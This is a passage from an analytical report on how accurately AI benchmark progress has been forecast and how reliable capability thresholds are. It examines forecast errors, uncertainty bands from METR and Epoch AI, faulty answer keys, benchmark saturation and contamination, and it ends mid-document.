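The outcomes themselves contain some measurement error. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after are hard to compare. For FrontierMath, the survey gave forecasters a starting score of about 24%, which came from OpenAI's own tests. Epoch AI's tests decided the outcome, and they had put the same model at no more than 18.7%. An apparently excellent forecast may have been accurate partly because errors cancelled out.

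About a third of respondents also gave 80% credible intervals, ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The share of intervals that contained the result ranged from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified, and averaged about 81% across the five benchmarks. This is a large improvement on the narrow distributions of 2021. But there were only five outcomes, all from one year, and hundreds of intervals around the same outcome cannot show how the forecasters would do in a year with a larger surprise.

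The survey included four questions on OpenAI's capability thresholds. OpenAI's safety framework at the time graded its models' risk as low, medium, high or critical in several areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity grade would rise from low to medium in 2025 and a 65% chance that the autonomy grade would. Both rose. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the grade for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, and it did too. The fourth question, on persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped that area from its framework, and such a decision is hard to forecast by studying models alone.

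### A scenario that ran too fast

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The score reached 74.5%, according to the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), so a forecast made only a few months ahead was off by 10.5 points. The best score at the end of the year was 80.9%, which means the prediction was more than six months early.

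Across all its quantitative predictions, the project judged that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, something the scenario placed a year ahead would take about eighteen and a half months. The project averaged predictions within categories before combining them, because seven of the fifteen were about compute. Counting each prediction equally instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

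In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the project's grade to between 70% and 90%. The two grades are not directly comparable, because the project had by then removed its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one that missed on SWE-bench Verified. But its forecasts of the future also moved earlier, after moving later during 2025. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

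### Forecasts that 2026 has already overtaken

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys experts, superforecasters and the public on AI about once a month. One survey asked about LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The 2026 forecast was therefore at least 19 percentage points too low, and the score forecast for the end of 2030 was reached nearly five years early. The problems change every quarter, so later scores could be lower, but the forecasts are judged against the best result.

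Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421 forecasters in AI Digest's survey, also appears to have underestimated progress on the time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which it succeeds half the time. On 14 January 2026, when the longest horizon on software tasks was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40. About a month later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the longest horizon in December would probably exceed 100 hours.

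That would be at least a fourfold error, equal to a little over a year of progress at the long-run rate. However, it is based on Cotra's revised opinion in February, not a measured outcome. METR's tests had too few long tasks to confirm or refute that opinion, and the 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Estimates also varied widely with the type of software task. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a forecaster raised an estimate of horizons on easily checked programming work from about four times METR's figure to about twenty times.

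### Direction, horizon and selection

The table lists the forecasts that have both a central estimate and an outcome. A positive error means the outcome was higher or came earlier than forecast. Most errors in time were calculated by assuming that log-odds rose steadily between two known scores.

| Quantity and target date | Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome | Error in points | Error in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
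| MATH, June 2022 | Hypermind, 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +3 years |
| MMLU, June 2022 | Hypermind, 2021 | 57.1% | 68% | +11 | not known |
| MMLU, June 2023 | Hypermind, July 2022 | 72.5% | 86.4% | +13.9 | +10 months |
| AI beats top virology team | Experts and generalists | after 2030 | April 2025 (matched) | not applicable | about +5 years or more |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | AI Futures Project | 85% | 74.5% | −10.5 | more than −6 months |
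| Novices' laboratory success with AI, 2025 | Experts and superforecasters | 27% | 5.2% | −21.8 | not known |
| RE-Bench, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 (not a percentage) | +3 weeks |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 | −5 to −13 months |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 62% | 82% | +20 | +6 months |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 | +3 months |
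| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 | +2 weeks |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, 2026 | Expert panel | 14% | at least 33% | at least +19 | nearly +5 years, on the 2030 forecast |

Nine of the twelve errors are positive, as were all four surprises in the persuasion tournament. Both negative errors on benchmarks are for SWE-bench Verified, where scores were already above 70%. Perhaps forecasters underestimate how fast low scores rise and overestimate how fast high scores do, but MMLU doesn't fit that pattern, since it started at 68% and still beat its forecast. Measuring errors in percentage points also exaggerates the tendency toward positive errors, because a forecast of 12.7% can be too low by 87 points but too high by at most 12.7.

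Forecasts of the four percentage scores in AI Digest's survey were too low by 6.6 points on average, and their average absolute error was 10.1 points. Adding 6.6 points to every forecast would have improved the forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld but worsened those for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, so a guard band would still be needed after correcting for this bias.

Forecasts tend to be more accurate over shorter horizons, though not reliably. The misses of about five years were all in forecasts for 2030 or later, while those in AI Digest's one-year survey ranged from two weeks to about a year. But the largest miss in points, on MATH, was in a forecast made less than a year ahead, and the laboratory forecasts were wrong about a trial that was already under way. Having recent information seems to matter as much as how far ahead the forecast is. Before OpenAI announced o3's results,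 the median forecast for FrontierMath in AI Digest's survey was about 30% below the eventual score, and afterwards it was about 10% above.

The well-known cases also give a distorted picture, because people write about forecasts that went badly wrong. Larger sets of forecasts chosen in advance give a different picture. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) cites an earlier analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected too *much* progress. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, graded all 69 of its predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Most of these predictions were about companies, policy and research rather than benchmark scores, so they are better evidence of the selection problem than of the size of the bias.

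The record of date forecasts has a further bias that careful selection can't remove. Suppose experts predict that AI will reach some level in 2030. If it does so in 2025, their forecast is immediately known to be too slow, but if it does so in 2035, nobody can show that the forecast was too fast until 2030 has passed. Any list of long-range forecast errors compiled in 2026 will therefore include forecasts that were too slow and hardly any that were too fast. The persuasion tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030.

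## How wide are the uncertainty bands on a benchmark extrapolation, and can they be trusted?

A forecaster can predict a benchmark score by fitting a curve to past scores and extending it. The forecast often comes with an uncertainty band, a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability such as 90%. One of the best-documented bands, from the research organisation Epoch AI, spans about eight months of progress at the recent pace. It is a reasonable guide to the next leading model if that pace continues, but it doesn't account for the chance that the curve has the wrong shape or that the trend will change. After the trend changed in 2024, nearly every later leading model fell outside the band around the earlier trend.

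### How a curve turns early scores into a date

Because benchmark scores stop at 100%, forecasters often fit a trend to a quantity that can keep changing steadily, then convert that quantity into a score with an S-shaped curve. The quantity may be pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training, or a latent ability, which statisticians infer from results on many tests. Forecasters can fit the trend against training compute or release date.

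For the second step, the usual S-shaped curve is the logistic function:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the ability at which a model scores 50% on the benchmark, and a controls how steeply scores rise around that point.

Suppose the best models scored 10%, 16% and 25% on a benchmark at six-month intervals, and a regulator wants to know when scores will pass 70%. One forecaster fits a logistic curve over time that levels off at 100%. Another suspects that a fifth of the questions are faulty, so fits a curve that levels off at 80%. Both curves pass within 0.3 percentage points of all three scores.

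| Months after the last score | Curve with a 100% maximum | Curve with an 80% maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 6 | 37% | 36% |
| 12 | 50% | 47% |
| 18 | 63% | 58% |
| 24 | 75% | 66% |
| 30 | 84% | 71% |

The first curve crosses 70% after 21 months and the second after 28. More data would not quickly show which curve is right, because even a year later the two differ by less than three points.

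Sampling error also adds uncertainty, on top of the choice of curve. If the benchmark has 200 questions, a model that can answer a quarter of all questions of that kind will typically score about three points above or below 25%, depending on which questions the test includes. The first curve would have crossed 70% after about 17 months if the last score had been 28%, and after about 27 months if it had been 22%.

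The trend can also change. If the log-odds of the score started rising twice as fast just after the last measurement, models would pass 70% in about 11 months instead of 21. A longer test reduces sampling error, and higher scores eventually show which curve is right, but past data can't rule out a future change in the trend.

### Tests on models left out of the fit

Researchers can check an extrapolation method by fitting it to some models and predicting the scores of others. Early results were encouraging. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used about 100 public models instead of training new ones at many sizes. They described each model by a few underlying capabilities and assumed that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities. By fitting S-shaped curves to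 small models, they could predict several abilities that had seemed to emerge abruptly in large ones. They could also predict GPT-4's performance on multi-step agent tasks from its results on simpler tests.

That last result starts from scores the model already has, so it helps a regulator who can test a model but not one judging a planned training run. For a new family of models, the regulator would also have to guess how efficiently those models use compute.

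Forecasts based on loss have a weaker record. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data on whether the loss of smaller models predicts how larger ones perform on particular tasks. The relationship should be linear after a suitable transformation, but it was close to linear in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setup could alter the trend completely. When the relationship isn't linear, a narrow uncertainty band around a straight-line fit is misleading.

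Schaeffer, Koyejo and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale*, asked why specific abilities are so much harder to predict than loss. Loss depends on the probability a model gives to the correct text, but a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. A model that gives the correct option a 30% probability gets the question right if three wrong options have 20% each, but gets it wrong if one of them has 40%. To predict the score, a forecaster therefore also has to know how larger models will spread probability over the wrong options.

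*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) compared six forecasting methods on 38 models from a public leaderboard. It then used one that predicts a model's Elo rating (a score based on head-to-head comparisons) from its release date, and its benchmark score from the rating. This method forecast that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2026, which was about six points too high and only a point closer than the forecast in AI Digest's survey. Yet the paper had warned that the method might be too conservative, because it did not account for gains from using more compute when a model answers.

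They also forecast a score of only 54% for general-purpose agents with little elicitation (effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools or further training). The 33-point gap between the two forecasts is more than five times the error in the higher one. If a rule sets a threshold on this benchmark without specifying how much elicitation evaluators must do, that omission could matter more than the forecasting error.

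Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve, ranging from a single straight line, which grows slowest, to a hyperbola, which grows fastest and reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a given date, measured the curve's errors on later models, then added one more model and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their errors up to six months ahead.

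On three of four measures of progress, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and companies train them heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Their line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. On the fourth measure, a set of machine-learning tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line did best.

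The winning pair of lines also relies on hindsight. Nobody could have fitted a separate line for reasoning models in the summer of 2024, because the first such models came out that September.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizons, measured in hours of human work, have no fixed maximum, unlike percentage scores. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. METR then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to its chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which this curve passes 50%, so it measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the agent works.

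METR estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping, drawing many random samples from the results and refitting the curve to each. The width of the resulting range depends heavily on how many long tasks the suite contains. METR first put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which used METR's data file as of October 2026, gives a range of 2.7 to 10.4 hours around an almost unchanged estimate of 4.9 hours. The ratio of the top of the range to the bottom fell from eleven to about four.

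The new tasks soon became too easy for more capable models, so the range for Claude Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR could say only that the next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours (Anthropic, *When AI builds itself*). In May 2026 METR warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a piece for METR, that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

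Suppose a rule applied to models with a time horizon above eight hours. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a separate width for each side of the estimate, there is about a one-in-ten chance that Opus 4.5's true horizon is above the threshold and about a one-in-six chance that Opus 4.6's is below it. So sampling error alone could misclassify either model even after METR had tested it.

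The ranges do not cover errors in the statistical model. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported correcting a mistake in regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones, which slightly flattened the trend. In a January post for METR (2026), one of the method's main authors had already warned that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

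Estimates of the growth rate have changed more than that. METR originally found that horizons doubled about every seven months. After the January update, the commentary *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months, and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Going from a horizon of 12 hours to one of 96 takes three doublings, which would take 21 months at the old rate and less than 11 at the new one.

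### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one scale of general ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes the method, which estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together from the scores of models tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. The method makes no assumption about how ability grows with time or compute, so forecasters can fit a trend to the estimates afterwards.

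Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses an arbitrary scale with no maximum, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Because the method fits all the data together, new data can change old scores. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 154.0 in an earlier data set and 153.1 by September 2026.

In the data of 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5, with a 90% range from 159.3 to 165.8. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. At 14 points a year, the 6.5-point range for Claude Fable 5 alone equals more than five months of progress.

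For the future, Epoch AI publishes a 90% band for the next model to set a record. It refits a straight line to 500 bootstrap samples of the index and adds the scatter of individual models around the line. The probability that a record-setting model released at date t scores no more than x is

average over the 500 fits of F((x − a − b·t) / s)

In each fit, a and b are the intercept and slope of the line, s is the typical distance of models from the line, and F is the Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails to allow for small samples. For 3 December 2026, the line is at 168.8 and the band runs from 165.2 to 175.0. The line reaches the bottom value about three months before that date and the top value about five months after it.

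A regulator would still have to convert this band into scores on a particular test. On a hypothetical benchmark where a model with an index score of 165 scores 50% and each further index point adds 0.15 to the log-odds, the December band becomes 51% to 82%, with 64% on the trend line. Models reach 70% at an index score of about 170.6. The trend line reaches that level in January 2027, the top of the band at the end of August 2026, and the bottom around May 2027. These dates leave out the error in converting index points to benchmark scores.

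The published ranges from METR and Epoch AI cover the following sources of uncertainty.

| Published range | Sampling error | Choice of curve | Change of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's range for one model's time horizon | included | not included | not relevant to a model that already exists |
| Epoch AI's range for one model's index score | included | not included | not relevant to a model that already exists |
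| Epoch AI's band for the next record | included, with the scatter of models around the line | not included | not included |

*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new statistical model for the index that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. The September band uses the older bootstrap method. Better estimates of each model's score would improve the first column of the table, but they would not show whether the extrapolation should follow a straight line.

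The band also doesn't account for the time between record-setting models. No model released between 9 June and mid-August 2026 beat Claude Fable 5, while the trend line rose by about two and a half points.

### How often outcomes fall inside the band

The direct test of a band is its coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside it, which should be about 90% for a 90% band. All 13 record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026 fall inside Epoch AI's band, but Epoch AI fitted the line to those same 13 models. Even if the models were new, 13 out of 13 would be weak evidence, since a band with exactly 90% coverage would contain all 13 about a quarter of the time.

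A harder test on the same data is whether the band around the older trend would have contained the scores of reasoning models. The first of them to set a record, o1-mini, was inside the band. Three months later, o1 scored 142.7, above the band's upper limit of about 139.2. If the older trend and its band are extended at the same pace, every later record-setter is also outside, so the band contains only one of 13 record-setters, or 8%, when it should contain 90%. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was almost 19 points above the old trend line, equivalent to about three years of progress at the old rate.

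Epoch AI's line for the old trend includes models released up to February 2025. A straight line through only the five record-setters from before September 2024 rises by about 2.3 points a year instead of 6, so a forecaster who had fitted one at the time would have missed by even more than in this comparison.

Epoch AI's April 2026 test measured the size of each curve's errors, which helps in choosing a curve but doesn't show how often results fall inside the uncertainty bands. In AI Digest's survey, people's ranges contained the results about as often as they were meant to. These forecasters did better than the old trend line, but they already knew about reasoning models.

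### Estimating a new trend after a break

Even after a trend breaks, forecasters may disagree about when it broke and by how much. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the index accelerated by 90% starting in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons accelerated by 40% starting in October 2024. The later analysis, which fits separate lines for reasoning models, found that the index grew more than twice as fast as before.

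Part of the difficulty is the choice of scale. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, a steady gain of 14 points a year on the index is equivalent to the time horizon growing sevenfold each year. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale of AI capability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, so a claim that progress is speeding up may partly reflect the choice of scale. A legal threshold at a fixed score avoids some of this problem, because the forecast only has to predict when models will cross it. But the scale still influences which curve forecasters find natural to extend.

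Anthropic has its own version of the index, based on both internal and public tests. Its chief science officer published scores from it, alongside pretraining losses, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 also had nearly identical losses, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. A forecast that inferred ability from loss would have missed that 22-point rise, which equals about 19 months of progress at 14 points a year. The public index's scores for the three OpenAI models are within about two points of Anthropic's, so the choice of tests seems to matter much less here than the break in the relationship between loss and scores.

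The growth rate of Anthropic's index is harder to establish than individual scores. In spring 2026 Anthropic estimated that growth had risen from 15.5 points a year to 28.8 if the trend changed with the release of Claude Opus 4.5, or from 15.7 to 67.4 if it changed one model later, with Opus 4.6. A 15-point rise would take almost a year at either earlier rate, about six months at 28.8 points a year and less than three months at 67.4. The fastest rate is based on about two months of releases, ending with Claude Mythos Preview, which was 5.8 points above the earlier trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days later, was only 1.0 point above that trend.

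By November, the data included more models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) included a chart of Anthropic's index with a trend of 29 points a year. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew the chart with different sets of models and found that a one-off jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also matched the data quite well. If so, future growth would be slower than a line through all the recent models suggests.

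Which slope to extend depends partly on why growth changed. AI may have begun to speed up Anthropic's own research, in which case growth might keep accelerating. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests instead that OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025 each had a single speed-up of about twofold when they adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Growth was roughly linear before and after each speed-up, so this explanation gives less reason to expect another one soon.

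METR saw unpublished evidence on this question, but much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outside forecasters have to choose between these slopes mainly from the published scores.

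## What do saturated or contaminated benchmarks do to a threshold?

Even a perfect forecast of a benchmark score can put a model on the wrong side of a capability threshold, because the score may misrepresent what the model can do. Errors in the answer key make good models look worse than they are, while training on the test questions makes models look better. Once the best models approach a benchmark's maximum, their scores barely differ even if their abilities do. Some of these faults shift a score by a point or two, but a few have shifted scores by 30 points or more, which is about as far as the worst forecasts of recent years missed.

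### Wrong answer keys and the ceiling

A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so close to its maximum that it no longer separates them. That maximum is often below 100%, because some questions are faulty. Let k be the share of faulty questions, a the model's accuracy on the sound ones, and m the share of faulty questions on which its answer happens to match the key. The expected score is

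score = (1 − k) × a + k × m

Suppose 5% of the answer keys are wrong and a rule covers models that score above 95%. A perfect model would miss the questions with wrong keys and score exactly 95%. A model that gets 99% of the sound questions right would score about 94%. The rule covers neither model. Yet it would cover a model with the same 99% accuracy that had also memorised half of the wrong keys, because that model would score about 96.6%.

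A regulator who wants to cover every model that answers at least 95% of the sound questions correctly should set this threshold at about 90% (0.95 × 0.95). The regulator can calculate this only if it knows how many answer keys are wrong, which benchmark makers have often discovered late.

Near the ceiling, even a large gain in ability adds little to the score. If the log-odds of a correct answer rise by 1.5 a year, going from 97% to 99% on the sound questions takes nine months but adds less than two points to the score on the whole test. On a test of 200 questions, chance alone typically moves a score by about as much, so those nine months of progress could easily go undetected.

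### How many questions are faulty

For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty. Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the questions checked. About a third of the virology questions had the wrong answer marked as correct.

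Ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on all the virology questions, but between 86% and 93% on the questions without errors. A threshold of 75% on the full set would have made all ten false negatives. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th on the full set and joint first on the questions without errors. A rule about biological weapons would probably use a narrow test like this one, so a low error rate across a broad benchmark doesn't show that the rule's test is reliable.

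Errors may be even more common in very hard tests, because few people can check the answers. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. A month later, a new version addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

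AI Digest's respondents made one of the best forecasts in the record when they predicted the FrontierMath score almost exactly, but that score, 40.7%, came from the uncorrected problems. If a third of those problems had answers that no correct solution could match, the same model would have solved about 61% of the sound ones. A regulator who read the published score as a measure of mathematical ability could have underestimated the model by 20 points.

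In a programming benchmark, the answer key is a set of software tests that a solution must pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, out of the benchmark's 500, that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one case, the code had to contain a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the problem description. Other tests checked for features that were not part of the description.

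If the 362 unaudited problems are sound, a model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score 83.6%. All three forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, which ranged from 85% to 88%, were above that ceiling. No model had reached even 83.6% by the end of 2025, so the forecasts would have been too high anyway. But some of the error that looked like excessive optimism about AI came from not knowing the benchmark's ceiling.

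The audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it was good at finding tests that reject correct solutions but bad at finding tests that accept wrong ones, which would raise scores. Nobody knows how common these lenient tests are in the rest of the benchmark.

### How fast benchmarks saturate

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, was meant to last. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in a paper of the same name in January 2025, the best score was 8%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, a result published with Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

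Tools such as web search account for only a small part of the rise from 8% to 74.2%. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports scores of 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. The whole rise averages nearly 2 log-odds units a year, so the gain from tools equals about two months of progress at that rate.

Suppose a legislator in January 2025 had set a threshold of 50% on Humanity's Last Exam, expecting models to reach it only in the distant future. Claude Mythos Preview passed it fifteen months later, in April 2026, with or without tools. The EU's objection period for an amended threshold could take up six of those months. The testing company Artificial Analysis now lists the exam among its "legacy" evaluations in *Intelligence Benchmarking* and uses a refined version, HLE-Diamond, in its current index.

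Humanity's Last Exam is not unusual. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks and found that 29 were highly saturated. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Their measure compares the best score on a benchmark with the fifth best:

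saturation index = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between the two scores divided by the standard error of that gap, which is the typical size of the error from chance. The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. The count of 29 includes every benchmark with an index of 0.7 or above.

That count depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues calculated it as if each test had only the square root of its actual number of questions. For a test with 500 questions, a best score of 80% and a fifth-best score of 75%, their method gives an index of 0.85, which counts as high saturation, while the usual formula gives 0.03, which counts as low. When they tried the usual formula on all 60 benchmarks, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% stayed in the same category.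 The index can also be high when the top models have similarly low scores. "Nearly half" is therefore a rough figure, and the ranking of benchmarks is more reliable than the count.

Keeping the questions secret did not seem to help, though the sample contained only four private benchmarks, too few to be sure. It would make sense if secrecy made little difference, because it prevents models from memorising the questions but not from getting better at the subject.

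### What a saturated test can still show

Suppose experts agree that anyone who could plan a dangerous experiment would also pass a certain test of basic laboratory methods. A model that scores 40% almost certainly can't plan such an experiment, provided the testers drew out its full ability. A model that scores 98% has the basic knowledge, but its ability might be just enough to pass the test or far greater.

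Sampling error makes this worse at the top of the scale. On a test of 200 questions, a score of 98% is consistent with a true level from about 95.0% to 99.2%. If log-odds rise by 1.5 a year, that range represents about 15 months of progress, while the range for a score of 50% on the same test represents about four and a half months. A model that answers every question correctly could be any amount better than the test requires.

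A regulator can therefore use an easy test to clear weak models, even after the leading models have saturated it. But treating every model that passes as dangerous produces false positives, because a model that passes may still be unable to do the dangerous task, as the 2025 virology results suggest. Waiting for stronger evidence about those models risks false negatives until a harder test is ready.

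Scoring an easy test differently can sometimes yield more information. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, grouped into families of four closely related prompts. The top five models answered between 96% and 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer every prompt in a family correctly on every try, those five models scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, which widened the spread from two points to twelve.

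Much of that extra spread comes from arithmetic. A model that succeeds 96% of the time would get four independent prompts all right 85% of the time, and one that succeeds 98% of the time would do so 92% of the time. The stricter score also suits only some target capabilities. Consistency matters for a model that has to run a long operation without supervision, but someone looking for a single software flaw can keep trying until one attempt works. Kelly and colleagues found that all five models scored 100% when one successful attempt was enough.

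### How contamination raises a score

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions or close copies of them. In the simplest case, the model has memorised the answers to a share c of the questions and would otherwise get a share a of them right. Its score becomes

a + c × (1 − a)

Memorising 10% of the answers raises a model's score from 60% to 64%, but a model that scores 93% gains only 0.7 points. Contamination raises weaker models' scores more because they would otherwise get more of the memorised questions wrong.

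The clearest measurement comes from *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems, had been in use since 2021, long enough for copies to spread across the internet. The researchers paid people to write a new version, GSM1k, from scratch without help from AI. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded problems where the two answers differed. The finished test had 1,205 problems.

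Comparing scores on GSM8k and GSM1k only works if the two tests are equally hard. When shown four GSM8k problems and one from GSM1k, people picked out the GSM1k problem 22% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes they solved an average of 4.1 GSM8k problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two models released before GSM8k scored about the same on both.

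The table shows results for nine of the models. The last column is an estimate of c in the simple formula above, calculated by dividing the drop by the share of GSM1k questions that the model missed.

| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Drop in points | Estimated share memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 12% |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 29% |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 13% |
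| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 20% |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.2% | 84.6% | 2.6 | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | 3% |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | −1.2 | none |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | none |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7% | 83.5% | −3.8 | none |

A threshold of 80% on GSM8K would have wrongly flagged Math-Shepherd and missed Gemini 1.5 Flash by a fraction of a point.

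Zhang and colleagues concluded that the leading models showed little sign of overfitting, meaning that they did about as well on new problems as on familiar ones. The researchers thought this was most likely because strong models learn to solve such problems whether or not they have seen the test. That may be right, but the experiment could hardly have detected memorisation in these models. GPT-4o missed only 7% of the new problems, so memorisation could have added little to its score on the familiar ones. The drop in its score from familiar to new problems had a standard error of about one point, so it could have memorised close to 30% of the answers without a clear difference in scores. The result shows that contamination had little effect on the best models' scores on an easy test, but their training data may still have been contaminated.

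The drops also depended on the worked examples in the prompt. With a different set, the drop shrank from 6.3 points to 3.4 for Phi-2 and from 6.2 to 2.3 for Llama 3 8B Instruct, but stayed above 7 points for Math-Shepherd.

### How testers detect it

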